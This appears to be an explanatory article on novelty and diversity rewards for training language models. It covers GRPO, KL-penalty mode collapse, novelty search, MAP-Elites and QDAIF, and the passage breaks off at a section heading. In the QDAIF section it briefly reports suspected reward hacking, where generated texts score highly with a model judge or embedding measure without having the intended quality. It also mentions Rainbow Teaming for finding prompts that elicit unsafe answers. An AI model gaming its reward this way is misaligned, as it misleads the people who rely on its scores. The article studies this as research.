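# Novelty rewards for language models: scoring a response by how far it departs from earlier outputs

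## How a reward trains a language model and what a novelty reward adds

A novelty reward is a score given to a language model's response for differing from other responses. Researchers use it in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that got higher numbers. Usually the number measures quality alone, and training that way tends to narrow the model's range of answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an open Meta model for quality only, and the number of clearly different answers it gave to a prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. A novelty reward is meant to counteract this narrowing. Researchers nearly always pair it with a reward for quality, because the easiest way to differ from sensible answers is to write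 nonsense.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and adds it to the text before drawing the next. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The model is called a *policy* because it gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Two responses to the same prompt are separate draws from the same distribution, so they may differ.

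A *quality reward* $r(x, y)$ then scores each sampled response. For a math problem, a program can check the final answer and return 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. No program can check a poem or a piece of advice this way, so developers use a reward model, a second network trained to predict how good people would find the response. Either way, the score depends only on the prompt and that response, not on the policy's other responses.

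For example, the policy might generate these four responses to the prompt "Suggest a name for a café by the sea". The names and scores are invented.

| Label | Response | Quality reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tide and Thyme | 0.9 | +0.75 |
| A′ | Thyme and Tide | 0.9 | +0.75 |
| B | The Harbour Cup | 0.7 | +0.18 |
| G | qx7 vlorp 88 zzt | 0.05 | −1.68 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that most of the work on novelty rewards builds on. Older methods train an extra network to estimate how well the policy normally does on a prompt. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. If $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a response $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the *advantage*

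$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here the mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage, lowers it for those with a negative advantage, and barely changes it for those with an advantage near zero. A clipping rule limits the size of each update.

B scores slightly above the mean in this group only because the group includes G. Once training has made random strings rare, a typical group might be A, A, A′ and B. The mean is now 0.85, and B's advantage is −1.73. The café name is as good as before, but the update pushes it down a little harder than it pushed down the random string in the earlier group. Part of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps when the scores are close together. Li and colleagues leave the division out of their own method for a related reason, which is that it amplifies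 noise in graded rewards. Without it, B's advantage would be −0.15, much closer to zero but still negative.

When all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this also happens when all the responses are wrong.

### The KL penalty

Most versions of GRPO also charge the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The charge is a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

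$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives $\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

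GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this does to any two responses. The constant cancels, which leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to suggest A and B, and A's reward is 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy suggests A about seven times as often as B, which seems reasonable. With $\beta = 0.01$, it suggests A nearly 500 million times as often. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues say is commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ times as likely.

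A stronger penalty would keep B, but it would also keep G. At $\beta = 1$, starting from equal probabilities, A ends up only 2.3 times as likely as the random string. The formula contains only a reward and a reference probability, so no setting of $\beta$ favours a response for being a decent alternative.

The best policy under a KL penalty can put nearly all its probability on a few options without ruling out the rest. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this policy gives every option some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that it cannot collapse onto a few of them. The probabilities are indeed above zero, but so is one chance in $10^{43}$, and an answer that unlikely will never be sampled in practice. The same analysis shows that the policy concentrates on the top scorers as the penalty weakens. A toy experiment in *Binary Rewards and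 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found such concentration with eight random starting models and $\beta = 0.02$. The trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time on average, and their randomness fell nearly to zero.

Some developers drop the penalty altogether. The training recipe in *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes it to avoid constraining the model's diversity. The formula explains why people both keep and remove the penalty for the sake of variety. It ties the policy to the reference model's spread of answers, which includes the reference model's tendency to favor a few of them.

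### Why a second good answer fades

On the café prompt, a policy that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.9, and one that splits evenly between A and B gets 0.8. Training on quality without a penalty therefore removes B, although a person choosing a name would probably like to see both.

The case would be less clear if B were exactly as good as A. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) study rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so the average reward is the total probability a policy gives to correct answers. A policy that always repeats one correct answer scores 1, and so does a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct answers. Because their scores are equal, chance in sampling determines which one training reaches.

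They explain those accidents as follows. In a group of $K$ draws, a correct answer with probability $p$ appears $Kp$ times on average, and each appearance adds to the update that raises its probability. More common answers are therefore reinforced more, so their probability grows faster. An answer with probability far below $1/K$ usually doesn't appear, so it gets no reinforcement, and its probability falls as the others rise because probabilities must sum to one. With groups of eight, an answer with probability 1% appears in about one group in thirteen. Lochab and colleagues observed this process in a small artificial policy with three correct outputs, where every probability is visible. Nearly all of the probability ended up on whichever correct output was most likely at the start.

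Theorists disagree about how strong this effect is. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that GRPO leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally correct answers unchanged on average, and that only sampling noise shifts the ratio until the model stops producing one of the answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, call the collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards.

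Much of the gap comes from the idealisation each side chose. Sinha and colleagues, like Lochab's group, apply plain gradient steps to the raw scores behind the probabilities, which move a common answer's score further than a rarer one's. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a flow in which equal rewards produce equal percentage growth. A real network matches neither exactly. Still, "inevitable" looks too strong for exact ties. In Sinha's equation, the ratio changes in proportion to the advantages, so it stops changing once all the remaining answers earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. But a quality reward does not bring the rarer answer back in any of the three accounts.

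### What a novelty reward is

A quality reward is a function of a prompt and a response. A novelty reward takes one more input, a *reference set* $S$ of other responses:

$$N(x, y; S)$$

A novelty reward is large when the response $y$ is unlike the members of a comparison set $S$. The set may hold the response's *siblings* (the other draws for the same prompt in the same training step), responses from earlier in training, or the outputs of a frozen model. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) observe that novelty is a nebulous idea until someone specifies "novel to whom?" They use the creativity theorist Margaret Boden's distinction between what is new to its producer and what is new in human history. They study the first kind because a record of the model's past behaviour is enough to check it.

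To turn "unlike" into a number, a common method begins with an *embedding*. A separate network converts each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in a space of many dimensions, and the *cosine distance* between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their directions: 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they stand at right angles. "Tide and Thyme" and "Thyme and Tide" should lie very close together, with "The Harbour Cup" further off. The novelty reward can then be the average distance from the response to the members of $S$,

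$$N(x, y; S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} d(y, s)$$

or the distance to the nearest member.

A scores lower than B when each is compared with the other responses in the group, because the group contains a near-copy of A. The ranking reverses if the same responses are compared with the output of a frozen model that always suggests "The Harbour Cup", since B then scores zero and A counts as novel.

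The extra term also lets the model learn from groups of responses that earn equal quality rewards. If four responses all earn 0.9 for quality, their advantages are all zero, so they don't contribute to the update. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that adding a diversity score makes the rewards differ, and the advantages nonzero, as long as the responses' diversity scores differ.

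### Four things that novelty is not

**Diversity** is a property of a set of responses. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected distance between two independent draws from the same model, and defines novelty as the distance from a draw to the closest of several responses by a base model. If a model always said A before training and always says B afterwards, every answer is novel relative to the old model, but the diversity is zero. A model that varies among stock answers has diversity without novelty. The two measures are directly related when each response is scored by its mean distance to its siblings, the other responses in its group. The average of these scores over the group equals the group's average pairwise distance, so each response's novelty reward is its own contribution to the diversity.

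**Entropy** measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different strings, regardless of what they mean. A policy that picks evenly among a thousand rewordings of "Tide and Thyme" has an entropy of about 6.9 (in natural-log units), while one that picks evenly between A and B has 0.69. The first policy's entropy is ten times higher, even though its outputs all express one idea. This is why Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call entropy blind to content, and why a bonus for random token choices can leave a model with a single solution in many wordings.

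**Low probability** under the policy differs from novelty, although rare answers are often unusual. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a rambling forty-word sentence that ends in "Tide and Thyme" can be far less probable than the bare words "The Harbour Cup" and still contain nothing new. B might also have a probability of 30% and be the only novel answer in a group where the other three draws were A. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) tests a version of GRPO that favours correct answers with low probability, without comparing texts. Diversity fell at first in its runs and later recovered, whereas under the other versions it only declined. So low probability and novelty can go together in practice.

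A novel answer can lack **quality**. G resembles no other answer in the group but is worthless as a name for a café. The same happens in less contrived text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examined a common measure of novelty based on unfamiliar runs of consecutive words, and found that human judges did not consider the great majority of the highest-scoring expressions creative. The judges did find some expressions with quite ordinary wording creative.

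### Counting different answers

Two measures recur in the experiments. The *distinct count* comes from NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that invite many different answers. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the test samples several responses to a prompt, a small classifier trained on human-labelled pairs groups those that amount to the same answer, and the score is the number of groups. The four café responses would score 3, because A and A′ form one group while B and G each form their own. The random string counts as a full answer, so the benchmark needs a separate measure of quality.

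*Pass@k*, a measure suited to problems with checkable answers, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy on a single try. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each try. Both score 50% on pass@1, but on pass@16 the first still scores 50% and the second scores nearly 100%. Lochab's group reports that training on correctness often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k at larger values of $k$, as one would expect if the model were losing its alternative solutions. A rise in pass@k is harder to interpret because it can also come from better accuracy on each try, so *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also checks the diversity of the responses directly.

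## Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms

Researchers in evolutionary computation rewarded novelty long before anyone tried it on language models. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with small random changes (*mutations*), and repeats. The score, called *fitness*, usually measures progress towards a goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley replaced this score with a measure of how much a candidate differs from earlier ones. They introduced this method, *novelty search*, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and tested it at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

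### Deception

Lehman and Stanley dropped the goal because of *deception*, the case in which following the objective leads away from the solution. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart seems the most direct way to free them, but it doesn't work. You have to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards.

The same thing can happen in a maze. Suppose a robot scores higher the closer it finishes to the exit, and a dead end lies right beside the exit. Robots in the dead end then outscore robots that have started down the long corridor to the exit, so selection removes the robots in the corridor before any of them reaches the exit.

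Lehman and Stanley loosely define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable time. Almost any hard problem meets that definition, so their argument depends on their experiments, which directly compared scoring by novelty with scoring by progress toward the objective.

### How novelty search works

In the maze experiments, each candidate is a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. The robot moves for a fixed time, and the algorithm records its final position as the candidate's *behaviour description*. Because the description excludes the route, many different networks share the same one.

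The algorithm then measures how empty the surrounding region is. The *sparseness* of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Lehman and Stanley used $k = 15$ and took the neighbours from both the current population and an *archive* of earlier candidates whose sparseness exceeded a threshold when they appeared. The candidates with the highest sparseness reproduce, and the exit matters only for deciding when to stop the search.

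Averaging distance over only the nearest neighbours gives substantially different scores from averaging over all earlier robots. If 100 earlier robots got stuck in the left corner of a maze and 100 in the right corner, 50 units away, a new robot that stops in the right corner is on average 25 units from the others. A robot that stops halfway between the corners, where none has stopped before, is also 25 units away on average, so both get the same score. With the 15 nearest neighbours, the robot in the corner scores about 0 and the one in the middle scores 25.

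The archive is meant to keep the search from returning to areas it has already explored. If the search compares members of a population only with each other, the population can leave an area and later return to it as if it were new. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, call this *cycling* and note that an archive limits it but does not eliminate it.

### The maze results

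Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with the same settings under three scores: novelty, closeness to the exit, and a random number. Novelty and closeness both depended only on where the robot stopped. Each run could use up to 250,000 evaluations, each of which was one robot's attempt. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
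| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the objective-based search about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. This is strong evidence that the hard maze is deceptive, since the same algorithm nearly always succeeded when it rewarded novelty instead.

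Novelty search had a smaller advantage on a second task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk. Its robots walked 4.04 metres on average over 50 runs, compared with 2.88 metres for the search that rewarded distance. The best robots walked 13.7 metres and 6.8 metres respectively.

The row for the maze without walls is the most relevant to language models. In a closed maze, a robot has to learn to get around obstacles to keep ending in new places. If it can leave the maze, it can keep ending in new places forever by wandering off at slightly different angles. A related difficulty in reinforcement learning is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise stays in front of random static. Lehman and Stanley conclude that novelty search needs a limited space of behaviours in some domains. They also note that objective-based search did no better in this maze.

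They then varied the behaviour description on the closed hard maze:

- With a 4-by-4 grid in place of exact positions, so that only 16 behaviours counted as different, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze.
- With 200 positions recorded along the route, which makes a description of 400 numbers, it was not significantly slower.
- With only the distance to the exit as the description, it solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

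If robots are described only by their distance to the exit, those at the same distance on opposite sides of it count as identical, so a robot on the right path can score as unoriginal because of another in a dead end. Distinguishing the *stepping stones*, the intermediate behaviours that lead to a solution, mattered more than the amount of detail in the description.

Lehman and Stanley warn against taking these results as proof that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective. Novelty search has no mechanism for refining a solution after finding one. They cite experiments in which Jean-Baptiste Mouret rewarded both novelty and fitness in the maze. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, while the combination found more exact ones.

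### MAP-Elites and competition within a cell

*Quality-diversity* algorithms search for many good solutions of different kinds. Adding a novelty score to a fitness score does this badly, because every kind still competes on a single scale. Mouret and Clune recount that Lehman and Stanley compared this to racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers, where the fastest butterfly would lose every race and disappear.

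Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, avoids the race. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. This gives a grid with one cell for every combination. After filling some cells with random solutions, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its solution with a mutation.
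2. Measure the quality and the features of the copy.
3. Find the cell that matches those features.
4. Store the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy is better than the occupant, and otherwise discard it.

The grid is both the archive and the population, so there is no separate novelty score to tune. A new solution enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there.

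For the café names from the previous section, the user might set up one cell for wordplay, one for place names and one for everything else. "Tide and Thyme", with a quality of 0.9, takes the wordplay cell. "The Harbour Cup", at 0.7, takes the place-name cell, because names compete only within their own cell. Under GRPO, it received a negative advantage when the other names in the group scored 0.9. The random string, with a quality of 0.05, would also get a cell, the one for everything else, and keep it until a better name for that cell turned up, because competition within a cell doesn't set a minimum quality.

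Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other algorithms on a pattern-recognition task for small neural networks, running each 20 times. The grid's two features were the networks' modularity and total connection cost. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid and found better solutions in the cells. Its best network also outperformed the best one found by an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. The lineages of some of the best networks often passed through several distant regions of the grid, which fits the idea that solutions of one kind serve as stepping stones to another. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain.

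Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note that MAP-Elites also needs many evaluations, and they try to reduce the number in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

### Quality-diversity with language models

It is harder to write a program that measures whether a story is a romance than one that measures a robot's height. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley et al., 2023) therefore uses language models to judge such qualities. Its system, QDAIF, runs MAP-Elites on texts, and language models both mutate the texts and judge them.

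The system produces a new text by prompting a model with a few texts from the grid and having it write another like them. A second model then answers a yes-or-no question about whether the result is good or on topic, and the probabilities it gives to the two answers determine the quality score. Its probabilities on a similar question, such as whether a story is romance or horror, determine which of 20 cells the text belongs in. The cells are narrower at the two ends of the scale, because the model's probabilities don't change evenly as a text becomes more romantic or more frightening.

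Bradley and colleagues tried this on opinions about eating vegetables and on stories about a spy and a politician. They ran each method five times for 2,000 steps and added up the best quality score in each cell. By this automatic measure, QDAIF beat every simpler method on every task. But the same kind of model had both guided the search and judged the texts, so they also asked people to judge the texts.

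Six people, co-authors and their colleagues, rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 and said what kind of text it was. The combined score is higher when a set has well-rated texts of every kind.

| Method | Combined human score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| The same three hand-written examples in every prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 |
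| Evolution for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |

QDAIF did clearly better than evolution for quality alone. Its lead of 0.005 over the fixed prompt is not evidence of a difference, because each row is based on only five texts from each of three tasks. The fixed prompt also got higher ratings for quality. However, Bradley and colleagues sorted every method's outputs into the same cells and chose texts from across the range, so the fixed prompt's five texts in each task were not a random sample. On this evidence, sampling 2,000 texts and sorting them afterwards worked about as well as evolving them.

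The poetry experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 wrote and judged poems for a grid of five genres and five tones, rating their quality from 1 to 10. QDAIF reached a total score of 130, against 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. But it left some cells empty until Bradley and colleagues named the desired genre and tone in the rewriting prompt. That version did about as well as asking GPT-4 for a poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone each time. If a designer can name the desired kinds of output in advance, a list of requests may be enough.

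The model judged a text's kind better than its quality. It agreed with a human rater about kind 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. Its quality scores tracked human ratings over most of the range, but not at the very top, between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect *reward hacking*, in which texts score well on a measure without having the quality its designers wanted.

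They saw more of it when they replaced the judge with embeddings. That version scored a text by how close it was to a query such as "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the top-scoring texts were very similar to the query. People rated the texts from the embedding version lower in all four set-ups they compared.

Defining the grid's features in words also does nothing to protect qualities that those words leave out. When the grid sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many neglected how the two characters interacted. Rainbow Teaming, a method for finding prompts that provoke unsafe answers, uses the same kind of grid.

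### What changes when a policy replaces the archive

QDAIF does not change its models' weights during the search, and its result is a grid of texts. Training with a novelty reward instead produces a changed policy, which weakens the analogy between the two in several ways.

Evolutionary algorithms and GRPO can both use a grid lookup, a count or a language model's verdict as a novelty reward, because neither needs the gradient of the score, which is how the score would change with a small change in the candidate. GRPO does use gradients, but only to adjust the probability of the response, and it takes the score as a plain number.

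MAP-Elites and GRPO differ in what happens after a single lucky find. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an excellent and unusual name, and produces it once. MAP-Elites would store the name and could use it as a parent from then on. GRPO would only make the name somewhat more likely. Even if the update doubled its probability, the next group of eight would have less than a 2% chance of containing it. So GRPO doesn't automatically gain the ability to build on rare finds, which accounts for much of the success of the evolutionary methods.

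*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method halfway between the two. It keeps an archive $A$ of behaviours, but it trains a network with weights $\theta$. At each step it makes $n$ copies of the network, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and measures each copy's novelty $N$ against the archive. It then moves the weights towards the noise that gave the most novelty:

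$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} N(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i, A)\, \epsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. As the archive fills, common behaviours earn less, and the policy moves on to others. *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Here the archive serves only as a yardstick. It lists what earlier networks did, but the current network may no longer be able to do those things.

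The behaviour description is harder to carry over to language models. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position because the task was to reach a place. People who use a ready-made text embedding haven't chosen which differences between texts should count. Novelty search still worked when Lehman and Stanley described behaviour with 400 numbers, but they attribute that result partly to their algorithm, which starts with tiny networks and adds connections gradually, so that simple behaviours come before chaotic ones. A language model is large from the start and can produce a random string as easily as a name, so the result may not apply to embeddings, even though they are also long lists of numbers.

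Text also resembles the maze without walls, because nearly all possible strings of ten tokens are nonsense and most of them are far from each other. Pretraining and a KL penalty make such strings unlikely, but a large enough novelty reward can still push a policy to produce them. Lehman and Stanley expected trouble in domains without natural limits, and suggested searching for novelty only among candidates that meet a minimal criterion. This is probably their most important lesson for text.

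MAP-Elites keeps each solution in its cell until a better one of its kind replaces it, whereas a policy has one set of weights for everything and can forget some answers while training on others. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes how this happens to game-playing agents that are rewarded for reaching new places, and calls it *detachment*. Suppose an agent explores part of a left-hand corridor, drifts into the right-hand one by chance, and trains there for a while. It may lose the ability to reach the unexplored end of the left corridor. The nearby part no longer gives a reward, because the agent has already been there, so it has no incentive to return. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) traces the problem to distant rewards combined with *catastrophic forgetting*, a network's loss of old skills while it learns new ones.

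*Go-Explore* (2019) solves this with an archive of places and ways to reach them. The agent first returns to a stored place without exploring, then explores from there. A language model has no need to return to a place, since each response starts afresh from the prompt, but it can lose an answer in the same way. If the policy stops suggesting "The Harbour Cup" while a memory of past responses still contains it, the name gets no novelty reward if it reappears. The memory prevents cycling, but it also removes the reward for recovering a good answer. If the reward compares a response only with others sampled alongside it, a forgotten answer counts as novel when it returns, but so does any other old answer, which makes cycling possible.

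*BR-NS* (2021) replaces the archive of past behaviours with two encoders. One is random and frozen, and the other is trained to copy its output on behaviours the search has already seen. A behaviour counts as new if the two outputs differ widely. This avoids the need to store and search an archive, but the trained encoder can presumably forget past behaviours as well.

A safer remedy is to keep the good outputs and train on them again. Bradley and colleagues mention using the texts from their grid as training data but did not test this. It is less clear whether this would preserve variety. Albalak and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, now argue that repeating past creative successes works against creativity.

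Unlike an archive, a policy can answer new prompts, which is a large advantage. A grid of opinions about vegetables doesn't help someone name a café, and filling another grid takes another 2,000 steps. Training can in principle teach a model to vary its answers to prompts it has never seen. The maze and walking experiments had no equivalent, because each search had a single task and ended with the networks that solved it.

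## What a response is compared with

The choice of reference set decides what "new" means. Margaret Boden calls creativity *psychological* when an idea is new only to its producer and *historical* when it is new in human history. A model could suggest the café name "Tide and Thyme" for the first time when a hundred cafés already use it. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short Persian literary texts, draws on this distinction and multiplies two scores, one for how rare a text is in the language at large and one for how rare it is among texts on the same topic. *GENIE* (2026), a measure tried on creative writing, scores novelty against a population of responses that must be defined explicitly.

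Training mostly works with psychological novelty. Albalak and colleagues argue that historical novelty is nearly impossible to confirm outside special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics. They add that the difference between historical and psychological novelty shrinks as models absorb more of what people have written. But a record of a model's outputs doesn't cover its training data. If a model repeats a café name from that data for the first time, the name is new among its outputs but hardly new to its maker in Boden's sense.

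### Siblings

Comparing a response with the others sampled for the same prompt takes the least compute and storage. GRPO already samples these responses as a group, so no earlier outputs have to be stored between training steps, and a group of 16 takes only 120 pairwise comparisons.

This reward favours whatever is rare in the group. Suppose a policy uses two stock names, "The Harbour Cup" and "The Seaside Café", and the distance between two responses is 1 if the names differ and 0 if they match. In a group with three Harbour Cups and one Seaside Café, the average distance from the other three responses is 0.33 for each Harbour Cup and 1 for the Seaside Café, so the update makes the Seaside Café more likely. If it later becomes the more common name, the Harbour Cup receives the higher reward. The same response therefore receives different rewards in different groups, which helps here because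 it pushes the policy back towards an even split whenever one name becomes more common.

When a group of four responses is split evenly between two names, each response scores 0.67, the highest average possible with two names. A policy that alternates between two clichés therefore does quite well. Adding a third name would raise the average, but another cliché would raise it exactly as much as an original name.

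### A frozen model from before training

The reward needs a record of ordinary answers to tell a third cliché from an original name. These answers can come from a frozen copy of the model from before training. The simplest way is to sample a few answers to each prompt once and store them. Creative priming stores eight per prompt. Because the stored answers don't change, a given response always gets the same raw score.

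Suppose the frozen model gives the same two clichés equally often. The table compares the alternating policy with one that always answers "The Salt Ledger", a name the frozen model never suggests.

| Reference set | Two clichés, half each | One unusual name, always |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings, average distance | 0.67 | 0 |
| Frozen answers, average distance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Frozen answers, distance to the nearest | 0 | 1 |

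The alternating policy's answers are diverse, but they show no deviation if the reward measures distance to the nearest frozen answer. If the reward instead averages the distance to all the frozen answers, each cliché scores 0.5 because it differs from the other. Albalak and colleagues use the average, which works well if the frozen answers cluster tightly, as in their illustration, and less well if the frozen model has several different stock answers.

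The policy with the unusual name has the opposite fault. All its responses earn the same maximum score for deviation, so every advantage is zero. Albalak and colleagues therefore require both properties when they judge a system. They first discard responses that are too poor or too close to the frozen answers, then measure how far apart the remaining responses are. The first step would remove all the clichés but keep the copies of "The Salt Ledger", and the second would find no distance between those copies.

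### Rewarding solutions that surprise the frozen model

A frozen model can also score a response without stored answers, because it assigns a probability to every text. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) based a bonus on these probabilities in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. They first trained it to imitate a DeepSeek model's correct puzzle solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that they found more stable on very long responses.

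Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more persistent in long calculations but less likely to change course. On hard mathematics problems, tentative guesses per solution fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and abandoned lines of reasoning fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus was meant to preserve both behaviors.

It works in three steps. The frozen model, a copy from just after the imitation stage, reads each solution and assigns a loss to every token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, so unexpected tokens have high losses. The method then averages the 100 highest:

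$$s(y) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{t \in \text{top 100}} -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Finally, it standardises these scores among the correct solutions to the same prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It clips the result to between −2 and 2 and adds a tenth of it to the reward. Incorrect solutions get no bonus. If three correct solutions have scores of 4, 5 and 6, their bonuses are −0.12, 0 and +0.12.

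The average covers only the top 100 tokens because a solution can run to about 25,000, most of them predictable formatting or routine steps. When the average covers every token, solutions to the same prompt get nearly the same value. Restricting it to the top 100 made the differences 10 to 15 times as large.

The bonus rewards correct solutions for departing from the frozen model, which is roughly what a KL penalty discourages. A training run with a KL penalty already computes the frozen model's probabilities, so the bonus adds little computation. Like any score based on probability, the bonus can't distinguish an unusual method from unusual wording.

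Maniparambil and colleagues chose a frozen model so that the target would not drift as the policy changed. This keeps the score $s(y)$ fixed but only partly fixes the bonus, which also depends on the scores of the other correct solutions in the group. The solution with a score of 6 earns +0.12 next to scores of 4 and 5, and −0.12 next to scores of 7 and 8. Any solution can receive a negative bonus if the others are surprising enough, and in every group the most surprising correct solutions gain at the expense of the rest.

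The table gives the results, in percent, on two mathematics tests. Both reinforcement learning runs started from the same model and used the same data and number of steps.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME25, pass@1 | AIME25, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no bonus | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
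| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

The model with the bonus scored seven points higher than the model without it on OlymMATH-Hard at pass@32, and almost the same at pass@1. This is weak evidence that the bonus preserved alternative ways of solving a problem. Of the test's 100 problems, both models solved 20, only the model with the bonus solved another 16, and only the model without it solved another 9. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur about 23% of the time. The checkpoint with the bonus was also the one from its run that did best on mathematics. On the easier version of the test, pass@32 was lower with the bonus, at 71.0% compared with 73.0% without it.

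The effect on the puzzles themselves was mixed. At the same checkpoint, accuracy with the bonus was lower on Bridges puzzles (46.0% against 79.5% without it) and Undead (47.0% against 57.0%), but higher on Pattern (66.7% against 53.5%) and slightly higher on Galaxies.

With the bonus, the model again abandoned lines of reasoning as often as it had before reinforcement learning, and guesses recovered to about 60% of their earlier rate. It is less clear that the return of these habits explains the new solutions. On the 16 problems that only this model solved, the characteristic patterns of guessing and backing out appeared in 3 of 24 successful attempts and 8 of 488 failed ones. The rate was much higher among the successes, but 21 of them lacked these patterns. The experiment also covers only one base model.

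### A growing memory

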